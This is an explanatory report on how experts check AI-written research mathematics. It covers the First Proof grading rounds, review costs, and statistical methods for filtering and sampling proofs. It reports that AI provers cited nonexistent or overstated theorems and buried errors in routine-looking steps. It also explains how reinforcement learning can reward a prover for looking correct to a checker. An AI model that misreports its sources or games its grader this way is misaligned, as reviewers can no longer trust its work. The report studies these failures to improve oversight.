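# Checking very hard mathematics by AI when expert review time is limited

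## Why is hard mathematics written by AI difficult to supervise?

During 2026, AI systems began to write proofs and calculations at the level of published mathematical research, and they now write them faster than qualified people can read them. Someone has to decide whether each piece of work is right, what exactly it establishes, and how far to rely on the next piece. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" both for this general problem and for methods that let a weaker or busier supervisor judge a more capable AI system's work. Mathematics is a good place to study scalable oversight because mathematicians agree unusually closely on what counts as correct, and software can do part of the checking.

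### Informal and formal proofs

A proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems, where each step follows from what came before. For example, we can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even by writing them as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2m + 2n + 2, which is twice (m + n + 1), so it is even.

An informal proof is ordinary mathematical prose written for human readers, and it leaves out some steps. For example, it may rearrange the terms of a sum without justification because every reader can supply it. Research papers leave out far more. They may replace a page of calculation with "a standard argument" and cite a theorem from another paper only by name. Anyone who checks such a proof has to rebuild the missing parts, which takes patience and knowledge of the subject.

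A formal proof is written in a programming language that makes every inference explicit, so that software can check it. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, together with Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems. In Lean, the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even looks roughly like `(hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n)`, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof that follows. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof fills hundreds of pages but whose statement is short, so a human supervisor can concentrate on the statement. But Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes formalizing a major result as "essentially an entirely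 separate project" from finding it.

Mathematicians insist that every step be justified because one bad step can invalidate a proof, even if hundreds of others are correct. For example, if a = b, then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling (a − b) gives a + b = b, so if both numbers are 1, then 2 = 1. Every step is valid except the cancellation, which divides by zero, and nothing that depends on it is proved, however careful the later steps are.

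Longer proofs are harder to supervise because they have more steps that could be wrong. Suppose an argument needs 300 steps and each is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that the whole argument is right is 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5 per cent. At 0.999 per step, it is still only 74 per cent. Real errors are not independent, and a bad step does not make the theorem false; authors often find a way round the gap. But the repair can also fail. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes mathematicians who rebuild a theorem after a tiny error and then find more errors that need fixing.

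### Provers, checkers and two kinds of mistake

The prover is the person or AI system that produces a proof or calculation. The checker is the person, AI model or program that decides whether to accept it. The review budget is the total number of hours that qualified people can spend checking a set of results.

A checker can reject a valid proof, which is a false rejection, or accept an invalid one, which is a false acceptance. Suppose an AI system produces 100 candidate proofs, of which 20 are valid. The checker rejects 2 of the 20 valid proofs, a false rejection rate of 10 per cent, and 72 of the 80 invalid ones, a catch rate of 90 per cent. It accepts the other 18 valid proofs and 8 invalid ones, so almost a third of what it accepts is wrong despite the high catch rate. This happens because the base rate, meaning the share of candidates that were valid before any checking, is low.

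The base rate of correct proofs may be low on hard problems. In a test called First Proof, 11 people gave AI companies and anyone else one week to prove ten lemmas (intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem) from their own unpublished work. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's agent six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Between them, the systems solved perhaps eight, at least in part. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved, said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

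### The price of a proof and the price of a reading

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. As worded, that is the total, or about $200 a problem, but Willison (2026), in a blog note the same day, and Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, read it as under $2,000 for each problem. On either reading, the sum is less than a month of a mathematician's pay.

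The figure leaves out the work people did with the model to prepare the manuscripts, though, and it covers only the problems that the model solved. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company tried other major problems without success. OpenAI did not publish how many.

A benchmark with a fixed list of problems gives a better idea of the cost of failure. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures and counted only formally verified solutions. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. Nearly all of Astra's failed attempts cost between $545 and $572 each at the model's actual prices, so the two successes came with more than $35,000 of failures. Solving a famous problem on demand is therefore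 not cheap, although producing a candidate proof is. For informal proofs, the checker's workload depends on the number of candidates, because a plausible but failed proof takes at least as long to read as a good one.

AI work on more modest research problems costs even less. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026), which studies equations for how a substance spreads while a flow carries it along, used a system called QED to write its proofs. The AI work for the whole paper cost about $600 and took less than 36 hours. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes another proof-writing system, reports costs above $200 per attempted problem and calls that expensive.

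Human reading has not sped up in the same way. When an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, five mathematicians worked through the argument to produce a version that people could follow. The ProofCouncil team collected 30 problems from researchers and got 27 outputs, six of which were still waiting for an expert's opinion when the team wrote up the work. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), on AI-guided work in Banach space theory (a branch of analysis), reports that verifying proofs, rather than generating them, was a principal bottleneck. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) reports that human effort in a project on a machine-learning algorithm mostly moved from generating arguments to verifying them. The models' responses took 64 hours in all, and asking models to criticize the proposed solution reduced the false claims but did not catch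 every error. Each of these reports covers a single project, but they agree that checking proofs takes substantial human effort.

Kallel and El Louadi express the imbalance between generating and auditing claims as two fractions. If generating one claim costs g, a given budget produces budget/g claims. If one audit takes a hours of expert time and H expert hours are available in a period, experts can audit H/a claims. As a hypothetical example, suppose the budget is $10,000 a month, each claim costs $200 to generate, each audit takes a specialist ten hours, and the field can spare 40 hours a month. The budget then produces 50 claims a month, and specialists can audit four of them. If the cost of generating a claim halves, the budget produces 100 claims, but specialists can still audit only four.

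The weak point in this argument is the assumption that H, the supply of expert review hours, stays fixed over a span of years. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this is an assumption, and they have not measured those hours. Money can buy some more of them. For its second round, First Proof planned to hire anonymous reviewers with grant money and donations from AI companies. But those reviewers come from the same small population that would otherwise be proving theorems or training students, and hiring seems unlikely to keep up if the price of generating mathematics falls several-fold in a year.

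The largest case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper in English. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

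### Too little time, too little competence, and errors that look right

"Not enough reviewers" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes an expert who could check a proof exists but doesn't have time. One of OpenAI's ten August results was a theorem about two-player quantum games that Henry Yuen had wanted for years, having proved a weaker version in 2016. Yuen received an advance copy of the proof a couple of days before the announcement but did not get round to it. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Yuen guesses that checking the calculations might take an afternoon. When time is short, it helps to spend the expert's time on the proofs that matter most, or to have software discard the hopeless candidates first. QED does the second. It runs its own checks, so the expert in the advection-diffusion project had to confirm only the 14 proofs that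 had passed.

More time does not help a reviewer who lacks the background to follow a proof. Another August result concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture, a question about whether certain groups can be recovered from algebraic objects built out of them. OpenAI supplied a formal proof, and the formal statement is only 223 lines long. Kallel and El Louadi point out that judging those lines takes a specialist in von Neumann algebras who also reads Lean fluently. Very few people have both skills. For some AI-written arguments, nobody may be able to follow the reasoning unaided, so checkers would need a method that does not depend on following it.

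A second AI model does not automatically make up for missing competence. ProofCouncil pairs an author model with a critic model, and both work from the same reading of the problem. If that reading is wrong, the critic is unlikely to detect the error. *ProofCouncil* states that detecting it currently requires an expert who knows the problem's intended meaning.

Referees have learned where human authors tend to make mistakes, but AI makes mistakes in other places. Scientific American reports two patterns from First Proof: models cited a published result as though it were stronger than it is, and they buried a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation, where a reader easily misses it. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, a member of the First Proof team, said that no human who knew the meaning of all the words would make such mistakes. "Students make errors, but they're definitely not trying to make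 errors," said Litt, who called the models "not very honest".

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more frequent. If the grader reliably misses some type of error, training does nothing to remove it. If the error also makes an answer look more complete, training can make it more common. Training then rewards the prover for looking right, and the errors that remain tend to be the ones checkers are worst at catching. This explanation does not require the models to be "trying" to do anything, which is open to doubt. The First Proof reports are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, since a system that was merely overconfident would produce some of the same output.

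How a reviewer should spend limited time depends heavily on where the errors come from. If errors are random, the reviewer can sensibly read the steps that look important and skim the routine ones. But when training has rewarded the prover for appearing correct, the routine steps are the ones to check, and experience with human papers becomes a poor guide. More time and expertise still help, but the checker also has to be hard for the prover to predict, or independent of the grading used to train the prover.

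### What the verdict is for

How much checking is enough depends on what somebody means to do with the verdict.

The familiar purpose of checking a proof is to decide whether to accept a theorem. The checker then has to judge only one argument, and its origin is irrelevant because a valid proof from an unreliable system is still valid. Accepting an invalid proof is harmful because other mathematicians will build on the result. Rejecting a valid one mostly causes delay, since the author can explain the argument again or write it out in more detail.

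A developer may instead want to use the verdict as a reward for training a model. Training can require many thousands of verdicts, far more than experts could review, so the checker will usually be a program or another model. Scattered mistakes by the checker mostly add noise, but consistent ones do lasting damage because the model learns from them. It learns to produce a bogus argument that the checker always accepts, and to avoid valid but unfamiliar methods that the checker always rejects. A checker that catches enough errors for a journal's first screening may miss far too many for training.

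The remaining purpose is to judge whether a system deserves trust on later work that nobody will check as closely. First Proof was designed for this purpose. Its team already had proofs of all ten lemmas and wanted to learn what the systems could do. Failures matter as much as successes in such a test, and so does how the sample was chosen. In the second round, the team therefore required companies to hand over their models so that it could run them itself. OpenAI's ten August results cannot be used to judge reliability in this way, even if they are all correct, because nobody outside the company knows how many attempts it made. Kallel and El Louadi propose that companies publish the number of problems attempted and abandoned, the method of selection, and the total spending, including on failures.

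Even a perfect record can support less trust than it seems to. The expert in the advection-diffusion project confirmed all 14 of the proofs that QED had accepted. This establishes that the theorems in that paper are proved, but it is much weaker evidence that QED's next proof will be correct. If the 14 are treated as a random sample of the system's accepted proofs on similar problems, a clean record is still compatible with an error rate of up to 19 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

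## How much expert time does checking take, and what do experts miss?

The usual way to check an informal proof is to have an expert read it. In peer review, a journal editor sends the paper to one or more referees. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, correctness is the thing referees are least able to guarantee when a proof is long. Greiffenhagen, who studied mathematical refereeing through 95 interviews with journal editors, quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos on this difficulty. Lakatos thought that spotting a mistake in an informal proof takes as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and sometimes takes decades.

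The best evidence on how experts handle AI proofs comes from First Proof, which ran three rounds in 2026 and tightened its grading after the first round.

### Round one: no referees

First Proof's first round, in February 2026, had no funding and no formal grading process. Each of the ten lemmas had a human proof of at most five pages, which the organizers released after the deadline. Entrants ran their own systems, and mathematicians argued over the answers on a public message board. To help them, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) wrote *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, which discusses the best answers the organizers had obtained from public models beforehand.

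Those models had produced a confident proof of every lemma, but only two of the proofs were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The AI companies' internal models did better, though it was hard to tell by how much. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that six of its ten answers had a high chance of being correct. Although OpenAI had taken feedback from mathematicians during its week of work, others almost immediately pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, note that expert criticism led to a reassessment of one answer that had first looked likely to be correct. By mid-March, Scientific American was counting five answers instead of six.

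A month after the deadline, experts still disagreed about one of the six proofs credited to Google DeepMind's agent, Aletheia. The overall tally was also uncertain. A March estimate put it at about eight, while in June Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* put it at "at least six" and reported that the organizers had found some answers nearly impossible to vet. These were small results with short human proofs, so length alone is unlikely to explain why the answers were hard to check.

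### Round two: thirty referees for two days

For the second round, in June 2026, the organizers recruited referees and gave each modest research funding. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The organizers collected ten research problems with unpublished human proofs of at most eight pages, and had an expert check each proof. They then ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, meaning software that calls public models many times and has them check and revise the work.

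The systems returned 39 solutions. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade them. Each solution carried a random animal name to hide which system had written it, and two or three specialists read it. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level problems, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

Each referee placed a solution in one of four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Only the top two counted as a pass, so the boundary between minor and major revisions mattered most, and some referees asked where it was. The organizers told them to imagine a mathematician in the field repairing the error, and to choose minor revisions if they would accept the repair without reading it and major revisions otherwise. A correct and comprehensible solution had to pass,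 however bad its writing or citations. The editors then read the reports and settled on one verdict for each solution.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
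| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has nine verdicts because errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from answering one problem, and the Princeton team reports that timeouts or a similar fault corrupted part of its run. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave ProofCouncil "six or seven" passes and ChatGPT four or five, because some answers fell close to the pass mark.

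### Hours per solution

The organizers did not publish the referees' hours, but the schedule allows a rough estimate. If all 30 referees graded for two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours per solution. Each solution had two or three readers, so a single reading took about four to six hours. The solutions were at most 12 pages long.

Checking an isolated AI proof of an open problem would probably take longer than this estimate. A referee in round two could read several solutions to the same problem, so they had to learn the background only once. The referees also knew the right answer, which nobody does when a problem is open. Momus twice tried to prove a false statement, and the referees could reject both attempts without finding the faulty step. The estimate also leaves out the editors' time and the several rounds of invitations it took to find 30 qualified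 people.

Ordinary peer review of a mathematical proof takes half a year or more, though much of that is presumably waiting. First Proof got its verdicts in days by gathering the referees in one place and paying them. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organizers, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task", and few specialists are likely to do it often.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117, but grading them took about 120 hours of expert time, at 12 hours per solution.

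By the third round, in October 2026, the answers were better and cheaper, but grading them still took 30 experts two days, this time at Carnegie Mellon. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36, and that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The human proofs could now run to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so referees no longer had to combine a missing citation and a mathematical gap in one grade.

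The organizers also introduced negative scores to discourage wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of 0.5 or better counted as correct, and a missing answer scored zero. If every submission scored either 1 or −1, an answer with probability p of being correct would be worth 2p − 1 on average, so submitting it would raise the expected score only if p were above one half. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems and was right on three of the other five. It scored well below ProofCouncil, but the referees had five fewer proofs to check. One entrant is little evidence of whether systems can generally judge their own chances well enough for this to work.

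### How far graders agree

The editors' summaries from round two record few open disagreements, and none in which one referee would pass a solution and another would fail it. For example, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions, mostly to the wording.

The referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The solution relied on a "fact" that it attributed to the literature, but one of the works it cited proves only a special case and another is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, without completing one. They agreed that the step had no proof but disagreed about how hard it would be to supply one. That is harder to judge than whether a proof is missing, because it means estimating the difficulty of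 an unsolved problem.

This level of agreement may make the process look more reliable than it is, because the referees' opinions were not fully independent. They worked in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification. The organizers also did not publish an agreement rate.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between experts on easier material in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They collected 435 AI-written proofs for 145 problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. After a calibration phase to align their standards, five experts with strong competition backgrounds scored the proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem. More than one expert graded 41 per cent of the proofs, and their scores for those proofs were within one point of each other 87.5 per cent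 of the time.

Even with a reference solution, a marking scheme and practice, experts differed by two points or more on one proof in eight. Two points can separate a complete proof from one with a flawed lemma. The other 87.5 per cent include bad proofs, on which experts presumably agree easily. Even the strongest models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30 per cent of the problems. Research proofs come without a marking scheme, so independent referees probably don't agree more often on those.

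### Where the errors were

Some of the 22 failed solutions in round two were easy to reject, including at least five that were explicitly marked as incomplete. Those that looked finished took more expert time to reject.

Many of these went wrong at a citation. On problem 4, which came from Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, which contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, and anyone who opened the paper could have too. On problem 3, ChatGPT based its proof on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. Even a slightly weaker version of one of them would imply a form of an open conjecture, so the proof assumed something that may be harder to prove than the problem itself.

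ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 contained a subtler error. The task was to decide whether a certain equation for randomly disturbed heat flow has at most one long-run equilibrium. The argument needed a property to hold everywhere, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions that together have probability zero. (A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 1/2, but 1/2 is still a possible value.) Handling those exceptions was the whole difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection, but Abouzaid and colleagues judged that the error would be hard for a non-expert to isolate.

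Referees flagged wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least a dozen of the 39 solutions. They also found that the solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail but rush through the hardest ones, sometimes with the phrase "standard arguments". Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, another organizer, called this an unusual "texture".

An AI-written proof could mislead an experienced reader. Referees can't reconstruct everything, so when a human author uses advanced vocabulary correctly and handles the small steps with care, they take this as some evidence that the author also understands the large ones. Mohammed Abouzaid remarked after round one that no human who knew what the words meant would make these mistakes, which suggests that the inference fails for AI. A careful routine calculation is then little evidence that the next "standard" step is sound. Referees of human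 papers can also let many citations pass, because a human expert who cites a theorem has usually read it. Since the AI proofs in round one contained overstated citations, a checker of AI work has to open the cited paper, find the theorem and compare its hypotheses with the way the proof uses it.

Some correct solutions also took a long time to read. The Moonshot Harness's solution to problem 6 was essentially flawless, but one referee found its tangled arguments "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Moskowitz reports that some correct answers were so strange or clunky that they took a mathematician hours to decipher.

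We don't know how many errors the experts missed, because nobody has an independent answer key for the 17 solutions that passed. An organizer could estimate the share of errors that experts catch by planting errors in some solutions or sending the accepted ones to new referees, but either would take more of the experts' limited time. In round one, OpenAI counted six likely successes and the later count was five, so a first expert opinion can be wrong.

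### When reviewers find no error

Volunteers and invited specialists wrote assessments of OpenAI's ten results of August 2026. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 of these assessments, each on a single chapter of OpenAI's manuscript. Every chapter had one to three assessments. No confirmed substantive error in a principal result remains in these documents.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that they assessed the record of reviews and did not reconstruct the ten proofs. They also helped to organize the project and contributed to the reviews, so they are not independent of what they judge. The 18 documents do not represent 18 independent reviewers, and the reviewers checked to different depths. One assessment of chapter 1, on sphere packing, recomputed the central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) ≈ 0.6044, and got the same value as OpenAI, but expressly did not claim to have rederived all the estimates behind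 it.

Sienicki and Sienicki separate four outcomes of a review. A confirmed error is a false statement or invalid inference that the reviewer can show to be wrong. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without sufficient justification. An expository omission is a missing derivation that a reader can restore without changing the claim. "Verification incomplete" means that the reviewer did not check the step thoroughly enough to judge it.

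The last category matters because the reliability of a "no error found" report depends on how thorough the search was, and the report reads the same either way. In round two, 17 of the 39 solutions were valid. Suppose reviewers never reject a valid solution. If they catch half of the 22 invalid ones, they accept 17 valid and 11 invalid solutions, so an accepted solution has a 61 per cent chance of being valid. If they catch 90 per cent of the invalid ones, that chance rises to 89 per cent.

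Chapter 8 is the clearest case of incomplete verification. It proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits the volume of certain convex shapes with a single grid point in their interior. One assessment recommended minor revisions. The other recommended major revisions because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify independently. Neither identified an error. Averaging the two recommendations would hide the fact that particular steps still need to be checked.

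OpenAI also published a formal proof of the main result in each chapter, and Lean's kernel accepted them all. The theorems are therefore correct as formally stated, though this doesn't show that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. The reservation about chapter 8 concerns the written argument. Because the theorems passed this check, there may have been few serious errors to find, so we can't learn much from the audit about how many errors reviewers catch, but it does include an instructive false alarm.

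The false alarm came in chapter 6, on the quantum-games theorem that Henry Yuen had wanted for years. The theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that players win every round when they play a game n times. Let W_D be the event that they win all the rounds in some set D, and let W̄ᵢ be the event that they lose round i. One lemma uses the condition that P(W̄ᵢ | W_D), averaged over the rounds outside D, is greater than some number δ. Then there is at least one round outside D that the players lose with probability above δ, given that they win every round in D. Adding that round to D multiplies their chance of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ, and repeating the step lowers the chance further.

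The software that extracted the PDF's text for an early audit dropped the bar. Without the bar, the condition appeared to concern the chance of winning a further round, and the argument fails under that reading. If δ = 0.1, players who win each further round with probability 0.95 satisfy the altered condition, but adding a round reduces their chance of winning everything by only 5 per cent, and the argument needs a reduction of more than 10 per cent. The reviewer's objection was mathematically reasonable, and could have come with a counterexample, but it applied to a formula that OpenAI had not written. The auditors withdrew the objection after someone looked at the typeset manuscript.

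The same could happen to an AI checker that reads extracted text, and a second checker given the same file would probably confirm the mistake. Looking at the original page takes a minute or two, so it makes sense to do this before accepting any objection that depends on a sign, a bar or an index.

Experts can also gain confidence in a theorem without reading its proof. Chapter 7 shows that a standard problem, finding the point in a grid closest to a given target, is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of n^(1/400). Sienicki and Sienicki point to later work by Song that raises the factor to n^(1/8 − ε), for small positive ε. If the definitions and assumptions match, Song's result implies OpenAI's, even if OpenAI's proof is flawed. But a separate result can easily support less of a claim than it seems to. For chapter 4, Zhou independently found a pair of groups that refutes Connes's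 rigidity conjecture, while OpenAI claimed an infinite family of them. Zhou's pair confirms that the conjecture is false, but only OpenAI's own proof supports the infinite family.

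## How should a small number of expert reviews be allocated?

If one reading takes five hours, roughly as it did in First Proof's second round, 120 hours of review time allows 24 readings, very few compared with the hundreds of candidates AI systems can produce. The best way to allocate them depends on whether the reviewers want to find valid proofs among many failures, estimate how reliable a whole collection is, or judge one long proof.

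### Filtering out invalid candidates

On hard problems most candidate proofs are invalid, so experts who read all of them spend most of their time on proofs that fail. An automated filter can discard some of the invalid proofs first, but it may also discard a valid one. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) set a limit on the false rejection rate, the share of valid proofs that the filter rejects, of say 5 per cent. Within that limit, they look for the filter with the highest catch rate, the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. They call this one-sided verification. The limit applies to false rejections because experts read everything the filter passes and can still reject an invalid proof, but nobody rechecks a valid proof that the filter discarded.

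The saving in expert time follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are N candidates and the base rate is p, so pN of them are valid and (1 − p)N are invalid. Write FNR for the filter's false rejection rate and TNR for its catch rate. The filter passes pN(1 − FNR) valid candidates and (1 − p)N(1 − TNR) invalid ones. Dividing the total by the number of valid ones gives the expert reviews needed per valid solution retained:

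1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the review of the valid solution, and the fraction is the number of invalid candidates that experts read along with it.

If 5 per cent of candidate solutions are valid, experts need an average of 20 reviews to find each valid one. A filter that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of valid solutions and catches 36 per cent of invalid ones lowers this to 13.8 reviews. If it catches 58 per cent, the average falls to 9.4. Nie and colleagues measured roughly these catch rates for two AI checkers on research-level proofs. Out of 100 candidates, the better filter passes on average 4.75 of the 5 valid ones and about 40 of the 95 invalid ones. This saves about 55 reviews per 100 candidates, or more than 270 hours at five hours each, but loses an average of one valid solution per 400 candidates.

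The next table gives the reviews needed per valid solution at other base rates, with the filter's false rejection rate still at 5 per cent.

| Base rate | No filter | Catch rate 36% | Catch rate 58% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 67.7 | 44.8 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Filtering saves the most reviews when valid solutions are rare. At a base rate of 50 per cent, the 58 per cent filter saves about half a review per valid solution, which may not be worth losing one valid proof in 20. A better prover can save more reviews than a filter. Raising the base rate from 1 to 5 per cent cuts the number of reviews per valid solution from 100 to 20 without a filter, while using the 58 per cent filter at a 1 per cent base rate cuts it only to 45.

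Accuracy, meaning the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor way to compare filters when valid solutions are rare. At a base rate of 5 per cent, a filter that rejects everything is right 95 per cent of the time but finds no valid solutions. The 58 per cent filter is right only about 60 per cent of the time, yet it cuts the experts' work by more than half. When most candidates are valid, a checker that accepts nearly everything looks accurate even if it can barely tell right from wrong, as Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*.

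A checker with a high catch rate can also reject too many valid proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI checker that rejected all 10 invalid proofs in a test set but passed only 8 of the 11 valid ones. In one false rejection, the checker objected that the proof inverted entries that the problem, read literally, allowed to be zero. The human expert had tacitly assumed that they were positive. This objection is useful to an author, who can add the missing assumption. But a filter with the same error rate, used on a large scale, would discard more than a quarter of the valid proofs.

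### Setting the rejection threshold

An AI checker can usually give each solution a score, such as how often it finds a serious error when it checks the solution 16 times. The filter rejects solutions whose score reaches a chosen threshold. A set of solutions already known to be valid is enough to choose this threshold, because the one-sided objective concerns the false rejection rate, which depends only on valid solutions.

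Nie and colleagues asked for 90 per cent confidence that their filter would wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of valid solutions. If the threshold is chosen using 100 known valid solutions, it can reject at most one of them. A filter that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of valid solutions overall would reject at most one of 100 about 4 per cent of the time, but at most two about 12 per cent of the time, which is more than the 10 per cent risk they allowed. If the threshold rejected five of the 100, the true rate could easily be 7 or 8 per cent, because the 100 are only a sample.

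Nie and colleagues tried this on 50 other valid solutions and 58 invalid ones to problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Their system, OSVERIFY, rejected 2 of the valid solutions and 45 of the invalid ones. A simpler checker that voted on whole solutions rejected none, because at least two of the 100 known valid solutions had received 16 rejecting votes out of 16, so no usable threshold could meet the limit. The same checker had caught 38 per cent of the invalid Putnam solutions in the main experiments, where the thresholds were chosen after seeing the test scores. The catch rates of 36 and 58 per cent on research-level proofs also come from thresholds chosen this way, so they may be optimistic.

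A threshold comes with the guarantee only if enough known valid solutions are available to set it. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) gives the minimum number as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the limit on the error rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. For a 5 per cent limit and a 10 per cent risk, the minimum is 45 solutions, and the threshold must then reject none of them. The research-level test set used by Nie and colleagues contains 35 valid solutions. Even if a filter passed all 35, its underlying rate of rejecting valid solutions could be as high as 6.4 per cent, at the same 90 per cent confidence level.

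The known valid solutions should also resemble the proofs the filter will check. Official competition solutions are short and tidy, but correct AI proofs can be clunky, as some were in First Proof. A threshold set on tidy proofs may reject many more of the clunky ones. Mislabelled examples can instead make the filter too lenient. If it is allowed to reject only one in 100 known valid solutions, two invalid proofs mislabelled as valid could push the threshold so high that the filter catches very few invalid proofs.

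A filter can save more reviews if it also accepts some candidates without review. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best way to combine a check that uses few resources with one that uses many is to reject candidates that score below one threshold, accept those above a higher one, and apply the second check only to those in between. This is reasonable for a first screening, but less so for a theorem that other people will build on, because no expert would review the proofs that look most convincing.

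### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a system has produced 1,000 proofs that passed its own checks, and experts read 30 of them, chosen at random, to estimate how many are wrong. They find no errors. If a share e of the collection is wrong, the probability of 30 clean reviews is about (1 − e)³⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when e is about 9.5 per cent, so the experts can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 9.5 per cent. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent takes 59 clean reviews, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299. The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 30 clean reviews give about the same bound for 100,000 proofs as for 1,000.

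The conclusions that a few expert reviews can support depend mostly on choosing the proofs at random. Choi and colleagues separate what the verdicts establish by themselves from what the sampling method adds. If experts review 30 of 1,000 proofs and find them all correct, the error rate could still be anywhere from zero to 97 per cent, since the other 970 could all be wrong. Random selection justifies a narrower bound, but selection by the prover's developer does not.

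The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every invalid proof. Veterinary epidemiologists face the same problem when they test a sample of cattle to show that a herd is free of an infection, because their tests miss some infected animals. The formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* allows for this. If the error rate is e and reviewers catch a share s of the invalid proofs, the probability of 30 clean reviews is (1 − se)³⁰, and the bound on e becomes 9.5 per cent divided by s. The bound is 10.6 per cent if reviewers catch 90 per cent of invalid proofs, 13.6 per cent if they catch 70 per cent, and 19 per cent if they catch half. Reviewers who catch half would need 62 clean reviews to get the bound back to 9.5 per cent.

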